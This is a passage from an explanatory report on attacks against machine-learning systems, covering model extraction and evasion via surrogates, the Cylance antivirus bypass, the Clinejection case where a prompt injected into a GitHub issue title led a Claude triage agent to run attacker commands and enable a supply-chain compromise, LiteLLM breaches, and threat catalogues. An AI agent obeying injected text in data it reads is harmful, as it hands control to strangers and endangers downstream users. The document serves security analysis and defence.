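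The first row gives *b* = −1. The second row's score is 0.5 higher, so *w*<sub>1</sub> = 0.5, and the third row's is 2 lower than the first, so *w*<sub>2</sub> = −2. The outsider can now calculate the filter's score for any message without sending it. The queries have to vary both inputs, because three messages from new accounts would reveal nothing about the weight for account age.

Tramèr and colleagues introduced this attack in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). An API is an interface through which programs send requests to a service. *Attacking Machine Learning models as part of a cyber kill chain* (2017) reports that the method recovered two-class logistic models without measurable error after an average of 41 queries. The method also applies to neural networks, although the equations are harder to solve.

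Equation solving does not work on decision trees, because their outputs change in jumps. But inputs that follow the same path through a tree receive the same confidence value, so an attacker can use these values to label the paths and gradually work out the tree's structure. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) describes this method and lists Amazon and BigML among the services on which Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated extraction.

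### Why hiding the scores is only a partial remedy

If the invented filter rounds its answers to whole percentages, it returns 27%, 38% and 5% for the three messages. The same calculation gives *b* = −0.99, *w*<sub>1</sub> = 0.51 and *w*<sub>2</sub> = −1.95, so the copy is still good. Coarser rounding causes larger errors, but the attacker can reduce them with more queries.

Now suppose the filter returns only "spam" or "not spam", with the cut-off at 50%. For a new account, the answer changes at a length of two pages. The attacker can find that point by starting with the range from 0 to 10 pages and repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining range. Ten queries locate it to within about a hundredth of a page. Another ten find the corresponding point for one-year-old accounts, which is six pages. The line through these two points separates spam from other mail, so about 20 queries reveal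 every yes-or-no decision the filter would make, though not how confident it is.

Withholding confidence values can force an attacker to send up to 100 times as many queries, according to the 2017 survey. An attack that took 41 queries could then take 4,100, which at a hypothetical tenth of a cent per query would raise its cost from about 4 cents to $4.10. The increase matters more for a complex model or a service that limits use. But a filter must give some answer to be useful, and each answer reveals something about its rule.

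Another defence, described in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022), makes the user's computer solve a puzzle before it can read each prediction. The puzzles get harder as the service estimates that an account has obtained more information. The predictions stay just as accurate, so ordinary customers lose only a little time. But the service makes a separate estimate for each account, so an attacker who can cheaply open many accounts may be able to keep every puzzle easy, exploiting the same weakness that let virtual cars deceive Waze.

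### When a trick transfers from the copy to the original

An attacker can test thousands of changes on a surrogate without the filter's owner seeing them. The surrogate can be useful without being exact, because an input designed to mislead one model often misleads another, which researchers call transfer. This happens because models trained for the same task tend to learn the same regularities, including misleading ones. A surrogate trained on the original filter's scores is even more likely to resemble it.

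For two models that add up weighted inputs, the condition is easy to write down. If the attacker changes each input *i* by an amount *δ<sub>i</sub>*, the original's score changes by

$$\Delta = \sum_i w_i\,\delta_i,$$

where *w<sub>i</sub>* is the original's weight for that input. The attacker can see only the surrogate's weights. Suppose these are 4 and 3 for two inputs, while the original's are 5 and −1, and that a higher score means safer. Raising the first input by 1 adds 4 points in the surrogate and 5 in the original, so the trick transfers. Raising the second adds 3 points in the surrogate but costs a point in the original.

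A change can also move a message's score in the right direction but not far enough. If a message needs 4 more points to pass the surrogate and 6 to pass the original, raising the first input by 1 gets it past only the surrogate. Transfer may also fail if the original uses information that the surrogate never had, such as a sender's history, or if the original's owner has changed it since the attacker collected the scores. Proofpoint relied on both points when it replied that it updated its spam rules every five minutes and that scores tailored to one recipient may not apply to another.

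However, an attacker can tolerate many failures. If each message that passes the surrogate has an independent 10% chance of passing the original, the chance that at least one of ten such messages gets through is about 65%. Frequent updates lower the chance for each message and make old copies less useful, but they do not remove a regularity that the model relearns each time.

### Cylance's trusted program

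Cylance marketed its antivirus product PROTECT mainly on its use of machine learning, instead of a list of known threats, to recognise new malicious software. In July 2019, the Australian firm Skylight Cyber reported that the model had a strong bias towards one well-known computer game. Adding certain features of the game to a malicious file made it score as safe, although it did the same harm as before.

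Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes a security product whose model used 7,000 features, or measured properties of a file. The product ran on the customer's computer and included the trained model, so the researchers could buy a copy and study how it calculated its scores. Its log showed a score for each file, from −1,000 for the most malicious to 1,000 for the safest, which let them immediately see the effect of any change to a file. They therefore did not need to build a surrogate model.

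The bias probably came from an attempt to stop the product from blocking legitimate software by mistake. Cylance had a separate list of trusted programs, apparently for this purpose, and the game was on it. Skylight suspected that Cylance had then retrained the main model to accept such programs. Matching an entry on the list would have been difficult because the comparison used thousands of features. The main model, however, used resemblance to a trusted program as a proxy for safety, and it gave a small group of easily altered features enough weight to override signs of danger.

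Skylight tested 384 malicious files from online collections. Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019) reports that about 84% passed after the change and that the average score rose from −920 to 630 on the scale above. The score of WannaCry, the ransomware that disrupted hospitals in 2017, rose from −1,000 to 545. A stronger version of the change got 340 of the 384 files (88.54%) through. Skylight also ran altered files on virtual machines protected by the product, and the product did not stop them.

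Skylight went to the press before it told Cylance, though it withheld some details at first, as SecurityWeek also reported. BlackBerry (2019), which had bought Cylance that year, replied that this was "not a universal bypass" but a way around one component in certain circumstances. That is literally correct, since some files were still caught, but it understates the problem if the remaining components let the altered files run, as Skylight found. The success rate in Cylance's own tests was 50%, according to CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). The centre, which coordinates the reporting of software flaws, concluded that an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

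BlackBerry's fix added checks for manipulated features, changed the model to detect when some features carried disproportionate weight, and removed the features that were easiest to tamper with. BlackBerry began updating affected products automatically on 21 July, three days after Skylight's disclosure. Skylight's chief executive, Adi Ashkenazy, had predicted that retraining would be slow and costly, while Cylance's chief scientist, Ryan Permeh, had expected it to be quick. The first repair was quick, but BlackBerry did not report whether the product then blocked more legitimate games.

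BlackBerry commissioned SE Labs to test the updated business edition against common malicious files altered with Skylight's technique and others. The product caught every variation, according to BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019), which does not give the number of files. On 7 September, Skylight said that the home edition was still vulnerable and that it had been unable to check the business edition, so its account does not contradict BlackBerry's.

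The CERT Coordination Center expected the update to stop the known trick and make similar ones harder to find. It still thought the remaining features "almost certainly" left enough room for tampering, though it inferred this from attacks on other neural networks rather than from a test of the updated product. It advised customers to add other layers of protection, and developers to keep signatures and fixed rules alongside machine learning. According to Permeh, Cylance already used both, but the model's output took precedence over them.

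### Copying language models

A commercial language model is far too large to recover completely by solving equations, but Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024) recovered the last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. This layer turns the model's internal numbers into a score for every possible next token.

The attack works because a model has far fewer of these internal numbers than possible tokens. The token scores are *Wh*, where *h* is the list of internal numbers and *W* is the table of weights in the last layer. In a model with five possible tokens and two internal numbers, for example, every list of five scores is a weighted sum of the same two lists. An outsider who compares the scores from many answers finds only two independent patterns and concludes that the last layer takes two internal numbers. Carlini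 and colleagues found 1,024 in ada and 2,048 in babbage. They also determined the number for GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost under $2,000.

The outsider cannot recover the exact stored values of *W*, because a different table with correspondingly different internal numbers would produce the same scores. He also learns nothing about the layers before the last one, so he cannot run the model or offer it as a rival product. Still, the result disproved the assumption that a commercial API reveals nothing precise about a model's parameters.

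A competitor can build its own product by training a model on another model's answers, which is called distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic alleged that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to improve their own models. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of similar copying that month.

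These are accusations by competitors, not findings by a court or an independent investigator. Account records may show who sent the questions, but proving that a company trained a model on the answers requires evidence about its training data. Anthropic's figures average about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily reach. If the figures are correct, a per-account limit would have done little, and Anthropic would have had to recognise that the accounts were connected.

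### What a CVE entry can express

Proof Pudding also led to an unusual entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the main catalogue of software flaws, which gives each publicly known flaw a unique number. MITRE leads the programme and authorises other organisations to assign numbers. Security teams use the numbers to decide what to repair. American federal agencies usually interpret an order to patch all "known" vulnerabilities as meaning those in the National Vulnerability Database, where every entry must have a CVE number. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) describe this practice in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* and ask what would change if machine-learning flaws received CVE numbers.

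The identifier CVE-2019-20634 gave Proofpoint's customers and the researchers a common name for the problem, with links to the evidence and the vendor's advice. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) explains that someone could collect scores, build a copy of the filter and use it to write e-mails that the real filter would rate more favourably.

The standard CVE fields suit this flaw less well. An entry usually lists the affected versions of a product so that scanners can find them and administrators can update them. This one gives a date instead, 8 September 2019, the day after the conference talk, although Proofpoint's advisory lists all versions as affected. The database classifies the flaw as "Incorrect Comparison", a category that has little to do with copying a model, while MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634* gives the problem type as "n/a".

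The severity rating also covers only part of the problem. Proofpoint rated the flaw 3.7 out of 10, or low, and INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), the Spanish national cybersecurity institute's copy of the entry, lists the same number. Proofpoint's rating counts a small loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity. That accounts for the leaked scores but not for the use of a copy of the filter to change its results, which is the danger described in the entry.

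Cylance's flaw never received a CVE number, according to the CERT Coordination Center's note, although it had better-documented results and a patch. The definition of a vulnerability does not seem to have been the reason, because under the CVE rules that Spring and colleagues quoted in 2020, an issue counts as a vulnerability if the product's owner considers it one, and BlackBerry had called the flaw a vulnerability. An organisation that tracked only CVE numbers could have learned of the less serious problem and missed Cylance's.

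Spring and colleagues distinguish flaws in a product's configuration, its code, a communications protocol and an algorithm. CVE numbers mostly identify flaws in code. Proof Pudding involved a configuration problem and an algorithmic one: scores left the customer's network, and anyone who sees enough of a model's answers can imitate the model. Customers could correct the configuration, but no software version removes the algorithmic problem. A weakness in the cryptographic algorithm MD5 has a CVE number, but people can replace MD5 with a safer method, whereas any useful filter has to give answers.

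A trained model can also change while the product's version number stays the same. Suppose a vendor retrains an antivirus model overnight, and the share of altered malicious files that get past it falls from 84% to 4%. If a vulnerability entry lists only the product version, readers cannot tell whether it describes the old model or the new one. Marking the flaw as fixed would also hide the fact that 4% of the files still get through. A more useful entry would identify the model and its training date, describe the test, and give the attack's success rate before and after the repair.

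A separate catalogue, the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID, 2023), classifies Proof Pudding as an "Adversarial Example", an input designed to mislead a model, and places it at the deployment stage. This is more informative than "Incorrect Comparison", but AVID classifies Cylance the same way, so the label does not distinguish the leaked scores in one case from the badly weighted feature in the other. A security team would need that distinction to choose a repair.

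## A coding assistant's release process: the Cline and LiteLLM compromises

An attacker who cannot get past a security filter may still reach people through a software supply-chain attack, which alters a program before users receive it. Users install the program because they trust its publisher. In 2026, intruders published altered versions of Cline, a coding assistant, and LiteLLM, a library that lets programs use many language models. The intruder at Cline probably got in through a message written for an AI agent. LiteLLM's attackers stole credentials and did not have to deceive a model.

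### An agent that sorted bug reports

Cline is an open-source assistant that programmers use in their code editors or from the command line. It had reached five million installs by early 2026. Its developers work on GitHub, a site for sharing and managing code, where anyone with an account can open an "issue", usually a bug report. On 21 December 2025, the developers added an agent to sort new issues and write a first reply. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so its output can trigger actions. This one used Anthropic's Claude and ran automatically whenever someone opened an issue.

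The agent could read and edit files, fetch web pages and run any command on the temporary machine that GitHub provided for the job. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Khan (2026) showed that a stranger could exploit this by writing an issue title with instructions for the agent to install a program. He tested this on his own copy of Cline's repository, and Claude ran his program in every attempt.

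### Why a model has no firm line between data and instructions

Prompt injection occurs when a language model follows text supplied as data as if it were an instruction. At Cline, the software inserted each issue's title directly into the agent's prompt, next to the developers' instructions (Willison, 2026).

A conventional program can store and display any title without treating it as a command. A language model receives the developers' instructions and the stranger's text as a single sequence of tokens. Both influence the probability of every token in its response, and nothing in the calculation limits the stranger's text to supplying facts. Developers can mark where the untrusted text begins and train the model to ignore any instructions in it. This makes the model less likely to follow them, but it is a learned tendency that the software doesn't enforce. The model can't disregard the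 text entirely, because an agent has to read a bug report to sort it.

An attacker can also keep trying, as a spammer can with a spam filter. Even if the agent followed only 1% of injected instructions, 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Limits on what the agent can do are more dependable than its ability to resist injected instructions, because they still apply when an injection succeeds.

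### From an issue title to users' machines

Khan worked out how an attacker could get from the agent to Cline's users, and Cline's own *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) describes the same route. It runs from public text to the agent, through a shared build cache to the publishing credentials, and then to users' machines. Neither account proves that the intruder took this route, although Khan considered the agent the most obvious way in.

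The public text crossed a trust boundary when the agent read it. Cline's settings allowed any GitHub user to start the agent, including people without permission to change the code. If a maintainer had needed to approve each issue first, a person would have read a stranger's issue title before the agent did. This review would have used up some of the time that the agent was supposed to save.

The agent had more permissions than its task required. Cline allowed it to read the code and reply to issues on GitHub, but not to change the code. The agent could also run commands, which made that restriction much less useful. The usual control is least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access its work requires. Khan recommended limiting the agent to reading files and using a few necessary GitHub functions. An injected instruction could then have made the agent post a silly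 reply, but could not have made it run a program.

A build cache keeps copies of software components so that later jobs do not have to download them again. GitHub lets every job on a project's main branch read and write the same cache, even if the job is not configured to use it. An attacker controlling the agent could not overwrite existing entries, but could fill the cache until GitHub discarded them and then put altered components in their place. This became easier in November 2025, when GitHub started to discard entries as soon as a cache exceeded its size limit instead of once a day.

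Cline's nightly job, which published a test version around 2 a.m. UTC, took components from this cache, but its production job did not. Building the test version from fresh components would have stopped the attack at this step and added a few minutes to each nightly build.

The nightly job also held publishing tokens, which are secret strings that prove a publisher's identity to a software registry. They looked like test credentials but could also publish production releases. The VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX issue tokens to a publisher, and Cline published its test and production extensions under one name. npm can limit a token to one package, but Cline used the same package for both kinds of release. A separate publisher and package for test versions would have limited the damage to people who had chosen to install those versions.

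Cline told Khan that its production releases required a maintainer's approval, which had reduced the exposure. But that rule governed only Cline's own release process, and someone with a stolen token could bypass it by uploading a package directly to the registry. Cline has since switched npm publishing to short-lived credentials that work only for an approved GitHub job, so there is no permanent token to steal.

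The last boundary is the user's machine, where npm normally runs any installation script in a package. Users can turn off these scripts or "pin" a version, which means naming the exact version they want so that newer ones are not accepted automatically.

### Unanswered reports and the wrong token

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting system and by e-mail. He contacted a Cline developer on 8 January and the chief executive on 18 January, but neither replied. He e-mailed again on 7 February and received only a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February, 39 days after the first report, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes.

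The delay may have allowed the attack to succeed. Between 31 January and 3 February, several of Cline's nightly jobs failed in an unusual way that looked to Khan like the traces of a tool he had published earlier to demonstrate cache poisoning. If someone stole the tokens then, Cline had already had Khan's report for a month, and his disclosure on 9 February cannot have prompted the theft. His public tool may still have saved the intruder some work.

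Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states that an unknown actor exploited the same flaw eight days after the disclosure. Cline had removed the agent by then, so the intruder must have used a token obtained earlier. Cline had tried to revoke all the tokens. On 10 February, an anonymous correspondent told Khan that they had working credentials for npm and OpenVSX, and Khan informed Cline. Cline replied the next day that it had replaced all the credentials.

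Someone at Cline had deleted the wrong npm token. The staff had checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens, but that page did not display the exposed one. They had used the page as a proxy for whether the stolen token still worked. Cline now requires testing the old credential directly.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. It was identical to the previous version except for an added script that installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. The official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), records the same time and change. Cline released a clean version at 11:23 a.m., marked the altered one as deprecated seven minutes later and revoked the right token.

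The altered package had been available for about eight hours. The security firm StepSecurity put downloads at roughly 4,000, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Automated systems also download packages, so fewer people may have been affected, but Microsoft noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day. Cline's editor extensions, which most of its users have, were not compromised because Cline had replaced their tokens correctly.

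### A criminal or a demonstrator

Nobody has publicly identified the intruder. When Khan published, he wrote that he could not tell whether the person tampering with the nightly jobs was a criminal or another researcher. The AI Incident Database lists "threat actors" among the "alleged" parties.

The payload suggests that the attack was a demonstration rather than a theft. The attacker could have run any script on thousands of programmers' computers, but installed a well-known program and, as far as Cline could establish, took no data. If the same person sent the anonymous e-mail, they had also warned Cline a week earlier. A thief would have had good reason not to send a warning, which could have led Cline to revoke the token properly.

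However, a demonstrator could have proved the point without affecting anyone's computer, for instance by showing Khan evidence of access. The users had not agreed to take part. Rizwan calls the payload benign and says OpenClaw is not a security risk. In *Cline CLI npm Package Compromised via Suspected Cache Poisoning Attack*, an analysis for the security firm Socket, Gooding disagrees because OpenClaw has broad access to a computer and connects to messaging services. Gooding has the better argument. The script also fetched whichever version of OpenClaw was newest, so the users' safety depended on a second publisher they had not chosen.

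The intruder's motive therefore remains uncertain, but it makes little difference to the repairs, because Cline's controls would have let a password thief through just as easily.

### LiteLLM and the security scanner

LiteLLM lets programs send requests to different companies' language models through a common interface. Users therefore often run it alongside their keys for several AI services and cloud accounts. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reported that LiteLLM was downloaded more than 95 million times a month.

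On 24 March 2026 at 10:39 UTC, attackers uploaded an altered version of LiteLLM to PyPI, the main registry for Python software. A second followed 13 minutes later, according to the security firm Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says both contained a program that searched for passwords, cloud keys and other credentials, encrypted them and sent them to an address resembling LiteLLM's own. In the second version, this program ran whenever Python started, even if the user never opened LiteLLM.

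The attackers had bypassed LiteLLM's release process and uploaded the packages directly, so the public source code on GitHub was clean. LiteLLM believes the compromise began with Trivy, a scanner that its build process used to look for vulnerable components. A group known as TeamPCP had published a malicious version of Trivy on 19 March. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* describes how the group also redirected 75 of the 76 version labels of Trivy's GitHub component to its own code. A project that used one of these labels could then receive the attackers' code without any change to its own settings.

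On this account, the scanner stole LiteLLM's publishing credentials during a routine check. The connection is well supported but not certain. LiteLLM said it believed this while the investigation continued, and *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (Schaumann, 2026), a notice on a security mailing list, also qualified it with "apparently". The usual controls are to pin the scanner to an exact copy of its code, which nobody can redirect, and to run it in a job without access to publishing credentials.

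A bug in the malware led to its discovery. The malware crashed a computer belonging to Callum McMahon of FutureSearch while he was using the code editor Cursor, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware*. Integrity360 explains that it kept starting copies of itself until it overwhelmed the machine.

LiteLLM says that PyPI blocked the packages after about 40 minutes. At the average rate of 95 million downloads a month, that would mean at most about 88,000 downloads, if every one had taken the newest version. Other timelines suggest a longer exposure. Integrity360 puts the discovery at 11:48 UTC, almost half an hour after the block implied by LiteLLM's figure. An anonymous web page titled *SUPPLY CHAIN ATTACK* puts the end of the exposure at 13:25. Despite its 40-minute estimate, LiteLLM told anyone who had installed an unpinned version before 16:00 to check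 for infection.

Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the program with everything it needs to run, were safe because LiteLLM had pinned the image's components to specific versions. Pinning did not protect other users. Many of them may not have known they used LiteLLM, because another program had installed it for them.

Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that in August the security firm Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon's cloud service, Samsung and Cisco. The OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a public incident monitor, adds that the attack affected 434,000 software pipelines. These figures count where the malware may have found credentials,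 not how many companies the attackers later broke into. A company that replaced its keys in March may have lost nothing more.

### The flooded warning thread

McMahon's discovery led to a public discussion on LiteLLM's GitHub page, where users exchanged warnings and advice. Integrity360 reports that automated accounts flooded the discussion with comments at 12:44 UTC, and that attackers using maintainers' accounts closed it as "not planned", a label normally given to requests that developers reject.

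Other evidence makes the second part plausible. McMahon thought at the time that LiteLLM's author was "very likely fully compromised", and BoostSecurity's researchers treated the GitHub account of LiteLLM's chief executive as the attackers' pivot point. The flood is less well documented, and LiteLLM's summary of what happened in March does not mention it. The most precise description, 88 comments from 73 accounts in 102 seconds, comes from the anonymous web page. Its figures deserve little weight without a copy of the thread to check them against.

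If the report is correct, the attackers used a Sybil attack against the warning. Burying the instructions for a while would have let more people install the package, without the attackers having to persuade anyone that it was safe. A project can reduce this risk by also publishing warnings on a site that does not depend on the accounts under attack. The official advisories and Schaumann's mailing-list notice served that purpose here, though the notice came a day later.

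### LiteLLM's second compromise

LiteLLM strengthened its release process after March. It released software from a private repository, signed its Docker images and restricted publishing to an account tied to one laptop in its office, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. LiteLLM acknowledged that its own pipeline nevertheless built, signed and published a malicious version on 21 October 2026.

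*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traced this to a mistake five months earlier. On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM accidentally published a master key to a system the company used to run AI agents. Staff noticed, removed the file and listed the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it, and an attacker used it on 10 October.

To let the agents on that system propose changes to LiteLLM's code, the company had given them a GitHub token belonging to an owner of its whole GitHub organisation. The attacker took the token and used it to obtain two engineers' tokens. His first attempt to alter the release process failed because nobody approved the change, so he used the owner's rights to switch off the approval requirement. The altered process then built the release from a copycat repository whose name differed from the real one by a hyphen.

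Publishing normally required approval from the account on the office laptop. That week, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule to release bug fixes more quickly, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used two stolen tokens to do both. Jensen and Wang point out that he could have removed the rule himself with the owner's token, and they think he avoided doing so to leave fewer traces. If they are right, the relaxed rule helped him hide, but he could have succeeded without it. Revoking the key in May would have stopped him at the start.

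The package was on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites the security firm Wiz's count of about 49,000 downloads. Help Net Security reports 23 million downloads a week, which averages about 237,000 over the same length of time. Presumably most of the other downloads were requests for a particular older version, which is some evidence that pinning protected many people.

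Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen Amazon credentials gave access to. Security firms call this LLMjacking, which means running language models on someone else's account at the owner's expense.

The signatures did not help, because a signature shows which process produced a file and the attacker controlled that process. Checksums on web images have a similar limit. However, the build record for the Docker image listed the copycat repository as its source. A program that compared this name with the correct one before installation could have rejected the image despite its valid signature.

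### What AI contributed

| | Cline, February | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable way in | Message to an AI agent | Altered security scanner | Published master key |
| Publishing access | Stolen npm token | Stolen PyPI credentials | Three stolen GitHub tokens |
| Time available | About 8 hours | About 40 minutes, by LiteLLM's estimate | 1 hour 44 minutes on PyPI |
| Added software | OpenClaw | Credential thief | Credential thief |

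Only the Cline case probably depended on deceiving a model, and only at its first step. Khan and Rizwan agree that the individual techniques were already known. Rizwan accurately compares the agent's permissions to letting every GitHub user run commands on Cline's build machine. A badly written conventional script could have created the same opening. A programmer can usually fix such a script so that it treats a title purely as text, but no equally firm fix exists for a language model, so its permissions are the main thing to control. Developers are tempted to grant an agent broad permissions because they cannot list in advance everything it might need to do.

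The March attack on LiteLLM would have worked in much the same way on a library unrelated to AI. AI mattered mainly because a tool that connects to many models is often installed where valuable keys are stored. ITPro quotes Cory Michal, security chief of the software company AppOmni, who considered the attack one of the more serious recent incidents involving AI tools because it went beyond prompt injection or misused model behaviour. In The Decoder, Nvidia's Jim Fan drew a different lesson, that any text file an agent reads could become a means of attack. His warning fits Cline better than LiteLLM, whose attackers didn't need an agent to read anything.

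Waiting a day before installing any new version would have protected users in all three cases. But it would also delay urgent security fixes, and it helps only if someone else examines the new package in the meantime. The discovery in March was partly luck, since McMahon found the malware only because it crashed his computer.

LiteLLM at first suspected that the tokens in the October attack came from its logs, where Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code sometimes leaves them. Help Net Security and IT-Administrator reported this explanation, but Jensen and Wang later blamed the unrevoked key instead. In their explanation, AI agents still played a part, because the company had given the agents' system an owner's token so that they could propose code changes. A separate account with permission only to propose changes would have been enough.

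## What existing threat catalogues and standards cover, and what organisations do

Several organisations publish catalogues of known attacks on AI systems, which developers can use when assessing a system like Cline's. Researchers have also proposed ways to rank the attacks. The catalogues cover poisoned training data and prompt injection well, but they are much weaker on people who exploit a proxy through legitimate access and on leaks that happen without an attacker.

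### Four catalogues and their purposes

The most systematic catalogue is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It classifies attacks by whether the system makes predictions or generates content, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, what the attacker wants to damage, and what access and knowledge the attacker has. It is meant to give specialists in security and machine learning a common vocabulary, and does not recommend how much risk an organisation should accept.

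In this scheme, Proof Pudding involves two attacks. Copying Proofpoint's filter is model extraction, which NIST counts as a privacy attack because it reveals confidential information about the model. Using the copy to write e-mails that the filter rates more favourably is evasion, an attack on integrity. Each type of attack has an identifier, such as NISTAML.031 for model extraction. In June 2025, NIST announced that it had found an error on page x of the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, where the index of identifiers begins, and left the correction to a later revision.

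MITRE's ATLAS catalogue describes how attackers proceed. It has the same layout as ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional computer attacks. Each column covers a tactic, such as gaining access or stealing data, and lists the techniques attackers use for it. Case records link the techniques to real events and research demonstrations.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, publishes short ranked lists of security risks for developers. Its 2025 list for language-model applications puts prompt injection first. It also includes "excessive agency", giving a model more freedom or permissions than its task requires. A separate list for agents, published in December 2025, begins with attacks that change an agent's goal.

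Developers using STRIDE, Microsoft's general threat-modelling method, draw how data moves through a system and check each point for six kinds of threat, including tampering and information disclosure. In a 2019 supplement for machine learning, Microsoft advises them to assume that someone has poisoned their training data and to ask how they would notice. A companion document lists 11 ways to deliberately make machine learning fail. Spring and colleagues point out that the list includes attacks on suppliers, which academic surveys had largely ignored. In 2025 Microsoft added a taxonomy for AI agents.

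### Four events looked up in the catalogues

The table shows the closest entry in each catalogue for four events from the earlier cases.

| Event | NIST | MITRE ATLAS | OWASP | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An insurer adds diagnosis codes | Evasion, loosely, if the codes are false; otherwise none | None | None | Tampering if the codes are false; otherwise none |
| A city sends charts that contain personal data | None | None | None, because the lists cover only language models and agents | Information disclosure |
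| The buyer of a lapsed domain replaces training images | Data poisoning | Poisoning of training data | Data and model poisoning, if the model is a language model | Poisoning attack |
| An agent follows instructions in a bug report | Indirect prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection | Prompt injection, excessive agency, agent goal hijack | Cross-domain prompt injection |

The last two events fit well because researchers had already studied and named these attacks, but the entries for prompt injection cover only the first step of the probable route into Cline. Vassilev and colleagues leave conventional attacks to other taxonomies, so an analyst who used only theirs would miss the shared build cache and the publishing tokens. No catalogue of techniques has an entry for leaving a security report unanswered for weeks or for deleting the wrong token.

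Most of the catalogues do not cover Rotterdam's leak because nobody attacked the city. An analyst using STRIDE can still find it, but only if the system diagram includes the file sent to the journalists as well as the model and its inputs.

The insurer is the hardest case to classify. NIST defines an integrity violation as deliberate interference that makes a system perform badly against its intended objectives. An invented diagnosis arguably meets this definition. Recording an accurate diagnosis that a doctor in traditional Medicare would have left out also raises what Medicare pays, but it doesn't meet the definition, because Medicare's formula is then working as designed. It isn't poisoning either, since the government estimates the formula's weights from traditional Medicare data, not the insurers' records.

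Catalogues of attack techniques are arguably not meant to judge whether a proxy is valid. Vassilev and colleagues explicitly exclude flaws, such as inaccuracy, that cause failures without an adversary. That is a fair reason to leave out the hospital programme that ranked patients by cost, but it is less convincing for Medicare, where the insurers have a motive, access and a well-known method. A catalogue could describe gaming through authorised inputs without judging any particular proxy, much as it describes poisoning without judging any particular dataset. For now, an organisation that finds no match in the catalogues has to ask separately who would gain from changing its proxy.

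### Scoring attacks with a panel of experts

A catalogue of techniques also does not show which attacks deserve attention first. Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, tried to answer this with a threat ontology, a fixed set of concepts and the relations between them. In their ontology, an attacker with certain capabilities uses a technique to exploit a vulnerability in an asset, which has an impact on security. They based a typical pipeline on Uber's and Google's machine-learning platforms and listed 15 assets in it, from the raw data store to the tool that monitors a finished model. They then described eight threats and 21 attack techniques, with the access and knowledge each technique requires.

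To score the techniques, they asked eight experts to compare attributes of attacks two at a time. One question was whether an attacker would find it harder to obtain surrogate data or to manipulate what a sensor records, and by how much. A procedure called the analytic hierarchy process turns such answers into a weight *w<sub>k</sub>* for each attribute *k*. An attack's severity is then a weighted average of its scores *s<sub>k</sub>* on those attributes:

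$$\text{severity} = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

The procedure also checks whether each expert's answers are consistent. Suppose an expert considers a model file three times as hard to obtain as training data, and training data twice as hard to obtain as surrogate data. She should consider the model file six times as hard to obtain as surrogate data. If she says only twice as hard, her inconsistency ratio is about 0.12, which is above the limit of 0.1, and she would have to revise her answers. All eight experts ended below the limit. Their agreement with one another was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, which Bitton and colleagues considered strong.

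The experts gave most weight to what an attacker needs to have and know, and less to the damage an attack can do. The highest scores therefore went to attacks that require little more than query access to a model, including model extraction and evasion using a surrogate model. Poisoning scored relatively low because the attacker must be able to write to the training data.

That judgement is reasonable for a bank that trains a model on its own records, but much less so for a model trained on web pages, because anyone can buy a lapsed domain. The experts' agreement shows only that they held similar views in 2021. The score also leaves out what the attacker stands to gain, so an attack may be rated severe even if nobody has a reason to attempt it.

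Bitton and colleagues also extended MulVAL, a program that draws attack graphs, to cover machine-learning systems. An attack graph shows how an attacker could combine weaknesses to reach a goal. A step may require all of its conditions to hold or only one of them. In Cline's case, the suspected route depended on the agent, the shared cache and the publishing tokens, so removing any one would have blocked it. A stolen password would have been another way to reach the same goal, so the graph would show it as a separate branch.

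Such a graph helps an organisation find the cheapest place to interrupt an attack. But the program works only from facts and rules that somebody has entered, so it would not show that an insurer earns more by finding more diagnoses unless an analyst had thought to include that.

### Treating model flaws like software flaws

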